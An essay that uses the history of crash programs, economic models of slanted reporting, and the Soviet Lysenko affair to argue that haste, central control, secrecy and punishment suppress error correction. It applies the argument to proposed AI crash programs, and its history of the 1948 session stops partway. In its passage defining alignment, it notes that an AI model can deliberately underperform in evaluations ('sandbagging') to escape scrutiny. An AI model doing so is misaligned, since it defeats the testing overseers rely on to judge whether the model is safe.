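# How Centralized Crash Programs Suppress Error Correction, and What That Means for AI Safety

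## What a crash program is and how science corrects its errors

A crash program is a project that a government gives priority, money and a short deadline, accepting unusual cost or risk to finish fast. The phrase comes from American military research in the Second World War. In late 1940 the laboratories of the US Army Signal Corps built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the normal purchasing channels, and by 1944 the wartime research office had made "crash procurement" an administrative category. Much larger and more famous examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed, which was launched in May 2020 to speed up the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines. The US Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative was close to a crash program for AI. It spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of reaching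 machine intelligence within ten years.

Managers who have to shorten a schedule can add people and money, or they can overlap stages that normally follow one another. Overlapping is more worrying for error correction. If a factory starts making a part before the tests on its design have finished, a bad test result arrives after the factory has spent the money and several people have promised their superiors that the part works.

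In a centralized mobilization, one authority directs a whole field's people and resources toward one goal. The largest example is China's Great Leap Forward, which from 1958 set much of the country to making steel and raising grain output. It was also a crash program, but either can happen without the other. The crash program to build eighteen radar sets mobilized almost nobody, while the Soviet Union kept all of genetics under one authority for decades, long after any emergency had passed.

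Both are accused of damaging error correction, the processes by which people notice, report, check and act on mistakes. Ordinary science, which has no one in command, is a useful example of those processes.

### How science finds its mistakes

Scientists catch one another's errors more often than their own. A laboratory repeats a rival's experiment and gets a different result. A reader finds a flaw in a published argument. A young researcher builds a reputation by overturning an older researcher's result, and can risk trying because the older researcher does not control every job in the field.

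This doesn't require scientists to be unusually honest. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, saw no satisfactory evidence that they are, and attributed the low rate of fraud to scientists policing each other. He described four norms behind this policing. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or rank of the person making it, and that careers are open to anyone competent. "Communism", in Merton's sense, is common ownership of findings. Discoverers get credit for their findings but don't own them, and they have to publish to get the credit. Disinterestedness depends on scrutiny by other experts much more than on pure motives. Scientists may want fame as badly as anyone, but cheating is a poor way to get it when others can check their results. Organized skepticism means withholding belief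 until the evidence is in, even on matters that a church or a government treats as settled.

Merton had Nazi Germany in mind when he wrote, and he thought that centralized control in totalitarian societies left less room for science. He also noted that Louis XIV and Peter the Great had founded scientific academies, so a powerful patron does not by itself end criticism. His norms describe an ideal. Later sociologists proposed "counternorms", pointing out that scientists also guard their data and defend pet theories long after they should have dropped them.

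In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) explained scientific coordination by imagining a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces to a separate table, hardly any will fit together. If each gets a full copy of the puzzle, the team does little better than its best member would alone. The helpers work together effectively when they share one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever one places a piece, another can see the next move. Polanyi argued that a single authority directing the helpers would reduce their joint effectiveness to that of the person in charge.

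Published results let scientists see and respond to each other's work, as the visible puzzle does for the people assembling it. Scientists also maintain common standards without a central controller. Each understands only a small part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlap enough to link the standards of astronomy to those of medicine. Authority is "established between scientists, not above them". Polanyi did not mind if all the money came from one public source, provided that scientific opinion decided where it went.

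Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill", but his evidence is weaker than his argument. His main example is from Britain in 1945, when the committee that distributed government money to universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. The lists were vague, and the universities almost entirely ignored them. The failure of such mild coordination is far from proof that strong coordination would be ruinous. Polanyi also believed that whatever Soviet science had achieved came from individuals following their own judgment, and it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against that belief.

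Polanyi's argument also does not fully apply to crash programs, because he was writing about discovery, where nobody knows the result in advance. He set government and industrial laboratories aside, and he allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to a public task. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme for a technical use of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb provided one within months. Polanyi took this as proof that no planner could have steered Einstein, but it was a crash program that built the bomb. His point about neighbours does apply to crash programs, because if only a superior sees each specialist's work, the program loses the people best placed to find fault with that work.

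Correction can be very slow even with the neighbours in place. *When Errors Become Consensus* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of Justus von Liebig, a chemist who held that protein powers muscular work and who launched a meat extract based on that idea in 1865. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein, measured the nitrogen they excreted, and found that fats and carbohydrates had fuelled the climb. Liebig attacked his critics, and the belief lasted for decades. More recently, a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease was retracted in 2008 for falsified data, but was still being cited approvingly in more than 100 publications eleven years later. Neither case involved a political overseer or a deadline. Hu argues that science corrects itself only while correction keeps pace with the production of errors. He thinks industrial-scale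 fake papers and AI-written text have now broken that condition, and the fake papers also make Merton's remark about the "virtual absence of fraud" in science look outdated.

Peers, too, can ignore a dissenter. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published an experiment with astonishing results. The physicists Polanyi asked about it could find no fault in it, but they did not believe it or bother to repeat it. They were probably right. Polanyi accepted that scientists would sometimes dismiss good work in the same way, because he thought this was unavoidable if they were to keep out cranks.

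### Dissent, testing, reporting and stopping

In engineering, error correction comes down to four functions, and an organization can be good at one while lacking another.

Dissent is disagreement with a decision, expressed to people who can change it. In November 1961, NASA engineer John Houbolt wrote over the heads of several superiors to argue that Apollo should send a small lander down from lunar orbit instead of landing one enormous ship. NASA adopted the plan the following July. A dissent channel is a formal route by which staff can disagree with a technical or policy decision and receive an answer without having to break the chain of command, as Houbolt did.

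Testing checks a claim against the behavior of the object itself. Aviation rules require an airliner's wing to carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. When Airbus bent the wings of a test A380 in 2006, they broke just short of that load, and the company strengthened the design. Airbus ran the test but could not lower the requirement. Independent testing goes further by using testers whose pay, promotion and orders do not depend on people who want a particular result. Engineers often gather evidence from tests into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

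Reporting a problem does little good unless someone then stops the work, as the collapse of the half-built Quebec Bridge in August 1907 shows. An inspector, Norman McLure, found that steel members near the base of the bridge were bending, and took his measurements to the consulting engineer in New York. The engineer telegraphed the contractor's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the structure, but nobody there relayed the order to the site in time. The bridge fell that afternoon and killed 75 workers. Toyota's car plants are the usual example of the opposite arrangement. Any worker there who sees a defect can pull a cord, and the line halts unless someone quickly fixes the fault. That worker has stop authority, the recognized power to halt work on safety grounds, even against a superior's wishes.

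Scientists do plenty of dissenting, testing and reporting, but they have very little power to stop people from acting on an error. Fick and Wislicenus refuted Liebig but could not take his meat extract off the shelves. This is tolerable when a wrong idea can sit in a journal for twenty years and do modest harm, but much less so when the error is in a rocket that has a launch date.

### Four conditions that tend to arrive together

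Crash programs under authoritarian governments usually combine central control, haste, secrecy and punishment. Each does damage in a different way and can be found without the others, but people who write about these programs often treat the four as one thing, "the system".

When central control makes one body the employer, the funder and the judge of results, a dissenter who loses the argument has nowhere else to take it. Haste weakens testing by cutting it short or by letting the next stage start before the results are in. Private companies can fall into this without a central authority, through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, calls a "race to the bottom", in which competition drives rivals to reduce their safety precautions step by step.

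Secrecy hides errors from the people who would recognize them. In weapons work, it usually takes the form of compartmentalization, which limits each worker's knowledge to what the task requires. But scientists can also withhold findings without a state requiring it. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the English chemist who left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty.

Punishment discourages reporting and dissent, and most of its effect is on people who haven't been punished themselves but keep quiet after seeing what happened to a colleague. It ranges from a missed promotion to a prison camp, and a hospital in a democracy can use the milder forms. Rewarding good news can have a similar effect that is harder to notice. Economists' formal models of reporting show that such rewards give subordinates a reason to slant their reports, even when the boss threatens nobody.

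The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A slower schedule doesn't protect a scientist who fears arrest. Legal protection for people who report problems does little if compartmentalization keeps them from seeing the problems. A second laboratory with its own budget helps counter central control, but it may increase haste if the two laboratories race each other.

### The trouble with studying disasters

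Historians know the worst cases well because they ended badly, which makes those cases a biased sample. If a state runs forty large weapons projects, all to harsh deadlines, and eight end in catastrophe, anyone who studies only those eight will find a harsh deadline in every one and may blame it, even though the other thirty-two had the same deadline. Testing whether the deadline was a cause requires including the successes, but it also requires unhurried projects for comparison, and this state ran none. If every project was also secret, centrally run and policed by fear, the effects of those conditions could not be separated either.

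Hindsight makes this worse. After an explosion, investigators search the files and find the memo that predicted it. Few people search the files of projects that went well, which may contain just as many warnings, most of them mistaken. Without knowing how many warnings were wrong, it is difficult to tell a manager who suppressed a known error from one who took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. Hindsight can also bias the record in the opposite direction, because a program that made a serious error but avoided disaster by luck is remembered as a success.

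Comparison cases help by removing one condition at a time. A fatal accident in a country where engineers do not go to prison for speaking shows what can go wrong without terror. A secret, hurried program that kept its internal critics shows that internal criticism can survive secrecy and haste. But any two programs differ in many other ways, so these comparisons suggest a cause more than they establish it. Researchers can also use statistics to compare many provinces or plants under the same national campaign and test whether those with more zealous officials did worse. However, those officials were not assigned at random, and whatever put them in their posts may also have affected the outcome. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random, say to a harsher or a milder superior, but the stakes are small and the experiment may last only an afternoon. A finding supported by all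 three kinds of evidence deserves much more confidence than one based on the disasters alone.

### Why the question arises for AI

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, proposed a crash program for AI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission named two specific steps: multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders priority with suppliers. Both steps concern pace and scale rather than testing. The federal government's actions so far have been less centralized. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis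 Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up research with AI, which includes 278 projects according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Neither the mission nor the accord puts the companies under one command. Whether to do so is still debated, and the record of earlier crash programs is directly relevant to that debate.

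Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. The commission meant systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a much lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposed to measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are not general in the first place, so comparison with humans cannot define generality. The definition matters for a crash program because a vaguer goal leaves its leaders more room to decide for themselves whether they have reached it. The Manhattan Project could settle that question by testing a bomb in the desert.

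Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it somewhat more broadly, including specialized models and the systems built on them. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power because the frontier moves. It also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

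Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment failures are hard to test for because a model, unlike an aircraft wing in a load test, can perform below its real abilities in an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "sandbagging".

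## Models of why bad news fails to reach the top

People can also withhold information from whoever is evaluating them, and economists have been modelling how they do it since the early 1980s. In these very simple models, sensible employees who want to be paid or promoted keep bad news from their evaluators, even with no threat of prison camps and hardly any malice.

### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

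*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that set pay by a superior's judgment. Suppose a boss hires an engineer to measure the thrust of a new engine. The harder he works, the more accurate his measurement, but she can't see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true thrust in time to base his pay on it. She can only compare his report with her own rougher estimate, so she pays him more when the two are close. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes the pay arrangement this way.

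This works well enough while the engineer has no idea what his boss thinks. Her estimate is probably near the truth, since she was looking at the same engine, and his own measurement is his best clue to her estimate. He therefore measures carefully and reports what he finds. But once he hears a rumour about her opinion, he has two clues to the number that decides his pay, and the most profitable report lies between them. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that he may even spend time finding out what she thinks or what his colleagues are going to report. That effort is wasted from the boss's point of view.

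A manager could remove an employee's temptation to conform to her views by paying a flat salary, but then the employee has no financial reason to work hard. Prendergast showed that it can make sense for a firm to accept this and give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. He also found that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. So central control may be partly a result of unreliable reports as well as a cause.

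The effect builds up quickly when reports pass through several people. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer measures 4 on some scale and the chief of the program believes the answer is 10. Each of the three layers of managers between them moves the figure halfway toward the chief's view before passing it up. The first reports 7, the second 8.5 and the third 9.25. Seven-eighths of the disagreement is gone, and the last manager, who changed the figure by only 0.75, may feel quite honest about it. The halfway adjustment is arbitrary, and Prendergast's model doesn't have these three layers. The inflated grain reports of the Great Leap Forward are a better test of the idea than invented figures.

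A chief who knew that each layer halved the gap could recover the true gap by multiplying the reported one by eight. In practice she doesn't know how much shading has gone on. A report of 9.25 could come from an engineer who measured 4, one who measured 7 and had only two managers above him, or one who measured 9.25 and had honest managers. It is therefore rational for her to discount all such reports, including the honest ones. An engineer who resists the temptation to shade his report then gets little benefit, because the chief cannot tell that he did.

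Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's model. If the model were right about what bosses want, they would hide their opinions until the last moment and stop employees from comparing notes, but real bosses of yes-men do the opposite. The essay suggests this is because most bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly on whether their subordinates agree with them. A middle manager therefore makes her opinion clear to her staff while appearing to her superiors to welcome dissent, and whoever promoted her has little reason to expose the pretence. This seems plausible for a program with many layers, but the essay offers no data, and one reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in the places where he had worked.

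### When the chief knows that reports are slanted

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why even a clever chief who discounts the reports she receives often can't work back to the truth. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) summarizes their result. Reports become less precise as the interests of the person reporting and the person deciding move further apart, until it is rational to ignore the reports.

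For example, a project manager knows how ready a rocket is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. He would like the chief to act as if it were 10 points readier than it is, and she knows this. Both think the harm from a miss grows with the square of its size. An exact figure is useless to her, because he would add 10 if she believed it and 20 if she subtracted 10.

He can credibly tell her only whether readiness is below or above 30. She then acts as if the figure were at the middle of the range he reports, either 15 or 65. When the true figure is exactly 30, he wants her to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying. At any lower figure he prefers the low message, and at any higher one the high message. If he wanted only 1 point of exaggeration, he could credibly report up to seven ranges. If he wanted 25 points or more, he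 could not credibly tell her anything about readiness. The limit applies to good news too, so a manager whose rocket really is at 95 cannot make her believe it.

A much smaller conflict of interest can also distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares his boss's preferences except that he gives no weight to the value of her outside option, such as doing none of the proposed projects. When that option is moderately attractive, he recommends whichever project looks best to her, even if another would be better for both of them. Staff whose jobs last only as long as the program are in much the same position. They may sincerely want it to succeed but still avoid any recommendation that could lead someone to cancel it.

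These results assume that people calculate perfectly, which actual people may not do. In a laboratory experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) gave managers a choice between asking an informed worker for a report and letting the worker decide. The experimenters varied how likely the manager and worker were to want different things. That likelihood had no clear, consistent relationship with whether managers asked or delegated, although in models of this kind it should matter most.

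The models also assume that somebody knows the truth and decides what to do with it. In *Groupthink*, Roland Bénabou models people who avoid learning the truth or talk themselves out of it. He finds that denial is contagious when it harms others. If wishful thinking leads some people to press on with a doomed project, their colleagues' prospects get worse, which makes the facts more painful for those colleagues to face. Denial that benefits others is self-limiting. Protecting people who report bad news won't help much in a program where denial has spread, because few people will believe there is any bad news to report.

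### Contracts and tests as remedies

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can avoid Prendergast's trade-off between hard work and honesty and secure both. But the contract works only if the boss keeps to it after hearing unwelcome news. In a government program, a chief whom a minister can overrule or replace may not be able to promise that.

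A less obvious problem with paying people directly for bad news is that it can weaken their motivation to work. If the boss cancels a project because of an early warning, the employee's earlier effort never shows up in a result, so a bonus for success motivates him less from the start. Economists who have modelled early warnings find that the boss may do best by committing in advance to continue some projects that she expects to lose money. That may be acceptable in a film studio, but it is a poor policy for a rocket program, which has to find another way to motivate its staff if it wants both warnings and the freedom to act on them.

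Tests are more promising. De Bettignies and Zabojnik changed one feature of Prendergast's model so that the worker is rewarded when the firm's final estimate turns out to be close to the truth. Their example is a drug company, where clinical trials eventually show whether the firm understood its drug. The worker then gains nothing by echoing a boss who is wrong, because both of them want an accurate estimate. However, the boss may conceal what she knows, for fear that he will make less effort if he sees she already has a decent estimate.

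Nyman and Cummins reached a compatible conclusion in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, which studies competition for promotion. Employees become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. A crash program for a new weapon can meet both conditions for years, because its leaders have publicly committed themselves and the first full trial comes late. Testing parts early is therefore useful beyond what it shows about the parts, because each result gives the staff something besides the chief's opinion on which to base their own.

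### Chains of reviewers and parallel channels

Even honest people make mistakes, and an organization can multiply or cancel those mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two extreme ways of organizing fallible people who judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, several units can each approve a project alone, so one unit may accept a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

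The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose each reviewer passes on a valid warning with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.2. If a warning has to get past three reviewers in turn, a valid one has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, chance of reaching the top. With three parallel channels, a valid warning fails only if all three block it, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, chance of happening. The figures in the last column of the table assume that staff raise 100 warnings, of which 10 are valid.

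| Arrangement | Valid warnings passed | False warnings passed | What reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 20% | 7 valid, 18 false |
| Chain of three | 34% | 0.8% | 3.4 valid, 0.7 false |
| Two of three must agree | 78% | 10% | 7.8 valid, 9.4 false |
| Three parallel channels | 97% | 49% | 9.7 valid, 43.9 false |

A chief at the end of the chain gets about four warnings, most of them correct, so the system looks excellent to her. She never sees the six or seven real dangers it filtered out. A chief with parallel channels misses almost no real dangers but has to look into more than fifty warnings, over four-fifths of them mistaken. The better arrangement depends on the resources an investigation uses and the harm a missed danger does, and parallel channels should usually be better when the danger is an exploding rocket. A majority vote of three reviewers misses fewer real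 dangers and passes on fewer mistaken warnings than a single reviewer does. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large such bodies should be and how much agreement to require, given that every extra review uses resources.

A program should let any one reviewer send a warning to the top, but require all of them to approve a launch. When the same three reviewers decide whether to launch, each will approve an unsafe launch 30% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. If any one approval is enough, 66% of unsafe launches go ahead. If all three must approve, only 2.7% do. The two rules are consistent because under both, a single objection is enough to get attention.

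Vetoes also delay safe launches. With three vetoes, a safe rocket is approved on the first attempt only 51% of the time. If each round of objections takes a month to resolve and the reviewers then start afresh, the average safe launch slips by nearly a month. A chief with a political deadline will mind that delay a great deal, but she won't see the accidents the vetoes prevented.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they will not do if they all answer to one boss. If the 30% of dangers that each reviewer lets through are the ones the boss would be angry to hear about, all three reviewers let through the same ones. Three parallel channels then pass 70% of valid warnings, the same as one channel. Three signatures on a launch form stop 70% of unsafe launches, where independent reviewers would have stopped 97%, so about eleven times as many unsafe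 rockets launch. An outside observer counting the signatures would notice no difference. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between. Nobody has measured the 0.7 and 0.2 for an actual program, so the calculation is useful for comparing structures but not for estimating how many warnings a particular ministry lost.

### Why some rulers tolerate newspapers

A ruler who distrusts official reports can look for a channel that officials don't control. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, 2009) argues that this is why many autocracies have partly free newspapers. The ruler can't watch every local official, but independent journalists report on bad roads and missing money, so the ruler can punish or reward the right people. But citizens read the same newspapers. They may conclude that the ruler is the problem, and discover that many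 others think so too.

Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how much the ruler gains from competent officials. A ruler whose government is funded by taxes on a working economy gains a lot. One whose government is funded by oil can collect revenue even with a bad bureaucracy and has a very valuable position to lose, so he censors the media. The three economists tested this with data on many countries over time and found that media were less free where there was more oil wealth, especially in non-democracies, even after they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

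Those data are about oil and newspapers, so they apply to technical programs only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a program chief will tolerate independent inspectors while they help her by catching contractors who cut corners. They become a threat to her once they question a deadline she personally promised, which is when the program needs them most. Like an oil state, a crash program also has plenty of money, so its leaders suffer less from the waste that a good inspector would expose.

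### The theoretical case for a single authority

A serious argument in favor of central control starts from the "race to the bottom" among competing companies. In another invented example, two evenly matched laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Careful testing slows a laboratory down, but it cuts the chance that its winning system fails disastrously from 20% to 5%. Such a failure forfeits the prize. If only one laboratory skips the tests, it finishes first nine times in ten.

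If both laboratories test, each gets 47.5 on average. If only one tests, it can expect 9.5 and the one that skips can expect 72. If both skip, each can expect 40, and the risk of disaster is 20%. Each laboratory therefore does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and end up with 40 instead of 47.5. A single authority in command of both would order the tests and leave everyone better off. The case for doing so is stronger still if a disaster would also hurt bystanders.

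Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. More teams, and greater enmity between them, can raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can information, because teams that know how capable their rivals are may take greater risks. In Polanyi's account, by contrast, scientists do best when they can see each other's work. But the helpers he described were all trying to finish one puzzle, and they had no reason to place a piece carelessly in order to be first.

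The argument has two weak points. A national authority ends the race at home, but it may be racing another country and have the same reasons to skip tests. A single authority also exposes everyone to the same mistakes. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. A very capable leader does a great deal of good in such a system, partly by choosing capable people. Presumably a poor one does comparable harm. A single safety standard works the same way, because it applies everywhere whether it is right or wrong.

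The reviewers' arithmetic allows a rough comparison between rival laboratories and a single authority. Three rival laboratories, each able to release a dangerous system on its own judgment, are a polyarchy. If each recognizes the danger 70% of the time, at least one releases the system in 66% of cases. A single authority with three independent reviewers, each able to veto the release, releases it in 2.7% of cases. If the three reviewers all defer to the same boss, the figure is 30%. But if a warning must pass through three layers of management, and each layer passes it on 70% of the time, the authority releases the system in 66% of cases, the same as for the three rivals.

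## Lysenko and the suppression of genetics in the Soviet Union

From 1948 to 1964, the official biology of the Soviet Union held that genes do not exist. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, created this doctrine, and Stalin personally approved it. It was a long mobilization of a whole field rather than a crash project with one goal and one deadline, and Lysenko's influence lasted more than thirty years. But he rose during a food emergency, when the government kept demanding quick results, so haste played a part along with central control and punishment.

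### What Lysenko claimed and what geneticists held

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because the plants need a cold spell before they will flower, but a severe frost can kill them. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed, a treatment he called vernalization, then sowed it in spring and got plants that ripened the same year. The effect is real, and researchers in the United States and Russia had studied it in the nineteenth century. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky point out in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that none of those researchers had seen it raise yields.

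Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised yields and that treated plants passed the change on to their offspring. With Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher who joined him in the early 1930s, he turned this into a general theory of heredity, which they named "Michurinist biology" after Ivan Michurin, a celebrated fruit breeder who died in 1935. According to the theory, a breeder can "retrain" a plant by changing the conditions it grows in, and its descendants inherit the training. A grafted shoot was also supposed to take on hereditary traits from the roots beneath it. Lysenko later denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, an idea behind the disastrously close planting of crops in China in 1958.

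Geneticists distinguished a plant's hereditary makeup, its genotype, from its visible characteristics, its phenotype. Rich soil makes a wheat plant taller without making its descendants taller. A breeder who wants a lasting improvement therefore has to cross plants, grow several generations, and keep those whose offspring reliably show the trait. If Lysenko had been right, a few seasons of suitable treatment would have been enough. A fair test required only growing the offspring of treated and untreated plants side by side, under the same conditions, and comparing them.

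### A faster promise

The Soviet Union had excellent geneticists. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of them, had collected seeds in about fifty countries and organized a network of breeding stations and a state system for testing new varieties. In 1929 the government made him president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. He also headed the Institute of Plant Industry and the Institute of Genetics, so one scientist held the most important posts in his field.

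Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms and seizing their grain. About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Officials wanted better crops immediately. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, geneticists promised new varieties within four to five years, already quick for plant breeding, while Lysenko promised them within two to three. The shorter promise appealed more to people who could not judge whether either was realistic. When Lysenko missed a target, he promised something else.

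In November 1929, four senior plant scientists wrote in an agricultural newspaper that vernalization was promising but should be tested thoroughly before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored the advice and in 1931 ordered the immediate use of vernalization. Borinskaya and colleagues describe this order, whereas accounts of Lysenko's rise often mention a decree of the same year that set breeders a short deadline for new varieties.

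Vavilov himself helped Lysenko. He hoped that vernalization would let him control when plants from different parts of the world flowered, so that he could cross them. In 1932 he reported enthusiastically on Lysenko's work to the international genetics congress in Ithaca, New York. After the famine, the commissar for agriculture told him to give Lysenko full assistance, and he did so in good faith. As late as the summer of 1935 he vigorously defended Lysenko in scientific debates, as the historian Nils Roll-Hansen notes in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010). So for several years, the scientist best placed to expose Lysenko's error thought his work had some merit.

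### Tests that could not fail

Lysenko used questionnaires sent to farms, rather than controlled trials, to claim that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15%. In a controlled trial, a farm sows treated and untreated seed in neighbouring strips and weighs both harvests. A farm chairman filling in a questionnaire may have no untreated strip for comparison, and he knows the ministry wants a favourable answer. Even if he answers honestly, farms that treat their seed properly may also be better run in other ways that raise yields. Prendergast's engineer shades his report toward his boss's opinion, but he starts from a measurement, which the chairman may not have.

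In 1935 the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed a large body of yield data and found that vernalization added about 4 kilograms per hectare, according to the magazine Huxley. Lysenko had claimed twenty times as much. Ordinary Soviet wheat fields yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, so a gain of 4 kilograms would be about half a percent. The magazine also reports that farms had to sow twice as much seed because the treatment damaged so many grains. Sowing a hectare of wheat normally takes at least 100 kilograms of seed, so the extra seed would have far outweighed the gain. A popular magazine is a weak source for exact figures, but Borinskaya and colleagues agree that by 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because fewer seeds germinated.

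By then farms were using it on a large scale, and many officials had staked their reputations on its success. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failures, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. It also made bad results dangerous to report, because anyone who reported a poor harvest was either accusing someone else of sabotage or inviting the same accusation.

The same thing happened in parts of Soviet agriculture that had little to do with Lysenko. Stephan Merl's *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity...* describes a meeting of land surveyors in February 1937. A specialist from Saratov said his team had to convert 50–60% of the land allotted to wheat to forage grass because the soil was unsuitable. But if the surveyors classified too much land as unfit for grain, their superiors would treat it as "anti-state activity". A few months later the commissar for agriculture,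 Mikhail Chernov, told the Central Committee that some farms had orders to sow more land than they possessed. The police arrested him that November, and the state later executed him. By the end of 1938, according to Merl, the state had executed almost all the experts it blamed for low yields. The leadership half-heartedly changed course only after yields failed to rise.

### Two debates and an arrest

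Soviet geneticists got to argue their case in December 1936, at a week-long debate held by the agricultural academy. Vavilov, Konstantinov and others, including Hermann Muller, an American geneticist then working in the Soviet Union, criticized Lysenko's theory and experiments in detail. Lysenko's side replied that genetics was foreign, bourgeois and fascist, exploiting its historical links with eugenics, which the Soviet government had banned in 1930. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, the debate led the academy to give genetics more money but lowered geneticists' standing with party officials. The party leadership also postponed the international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937, and the organizers moved it to Edinburgh.

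In April 1937, with Stalin's Great Purge under way, Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were giving his work poor support. Soon afterward the state shot the academy's president and two of his deputies. It shot twelve of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, including these three. Lysenko became president in 1938.

The second debate took place in Moscow in October 1939. Party philosophers judged it, and 53 people spoke. Vavilov argued that every important foreign breeding program relied on genetics. American farmers had sown over 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938 and gained two and a half million tons of grain. He also complained that all Soviet breeding stations had to switch to Lysenko's methods, though no experiments supported the change. At the Polar Station, staff had given up crossing wheat and barley and taken up grafting.

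Lysenko interrupted to ask who had proposed replacing crosses with grafts, and where. Vavilov answered, "Obviously, under your influence", but could not name an order. There may not have been one, because a station director who knew what the academy's president believed would hardly have needed an order to make the change.

The philosophers rebuked Lysenko for using his position against his opponents but endorsed his view that genetics was impractical. In the summer of 1940, an American Marxist journal, *Science and Society*, published translations of three of the speeches as *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940). Its editors presented them as an answer to reports that the Soviet government used its authority to curtail scientific disputes. The police arrested Vavilov that August, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

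Borinskaya and colleagues trace Vavilov's arrest to a letter that Lysenko and Prezent sent to the prime minister in June 1939. In it, they accused Vavilov of anti-Soviet statements and of trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. After the arrest, Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics. One of Vavilov's former students, who had changed sides, took over the Institute of Plant Industry and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of that institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and another twelve spent years in prison or exile. Lysenko could dismantle genetics as quickly as Vavilov had built it up because both worked through central posts. Sah and Stiglitz found this risk in centralized appointments, though the Soviet case also involved terror.

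### The August 1948 session

The geneticists came close to recovering. After the war, biologists sent the Central Committee many complaints about Lysenko. The plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had gained influence in the party, quietly asked British and American colleagues to criticize Lysenko in print. They did, and deJong-Lambert and Krementsov report that the criticism made a serious impression on Soviet officials. Then the Cold War began, and officials came to treat friendships with Western scientists as evidence of disloyalty.

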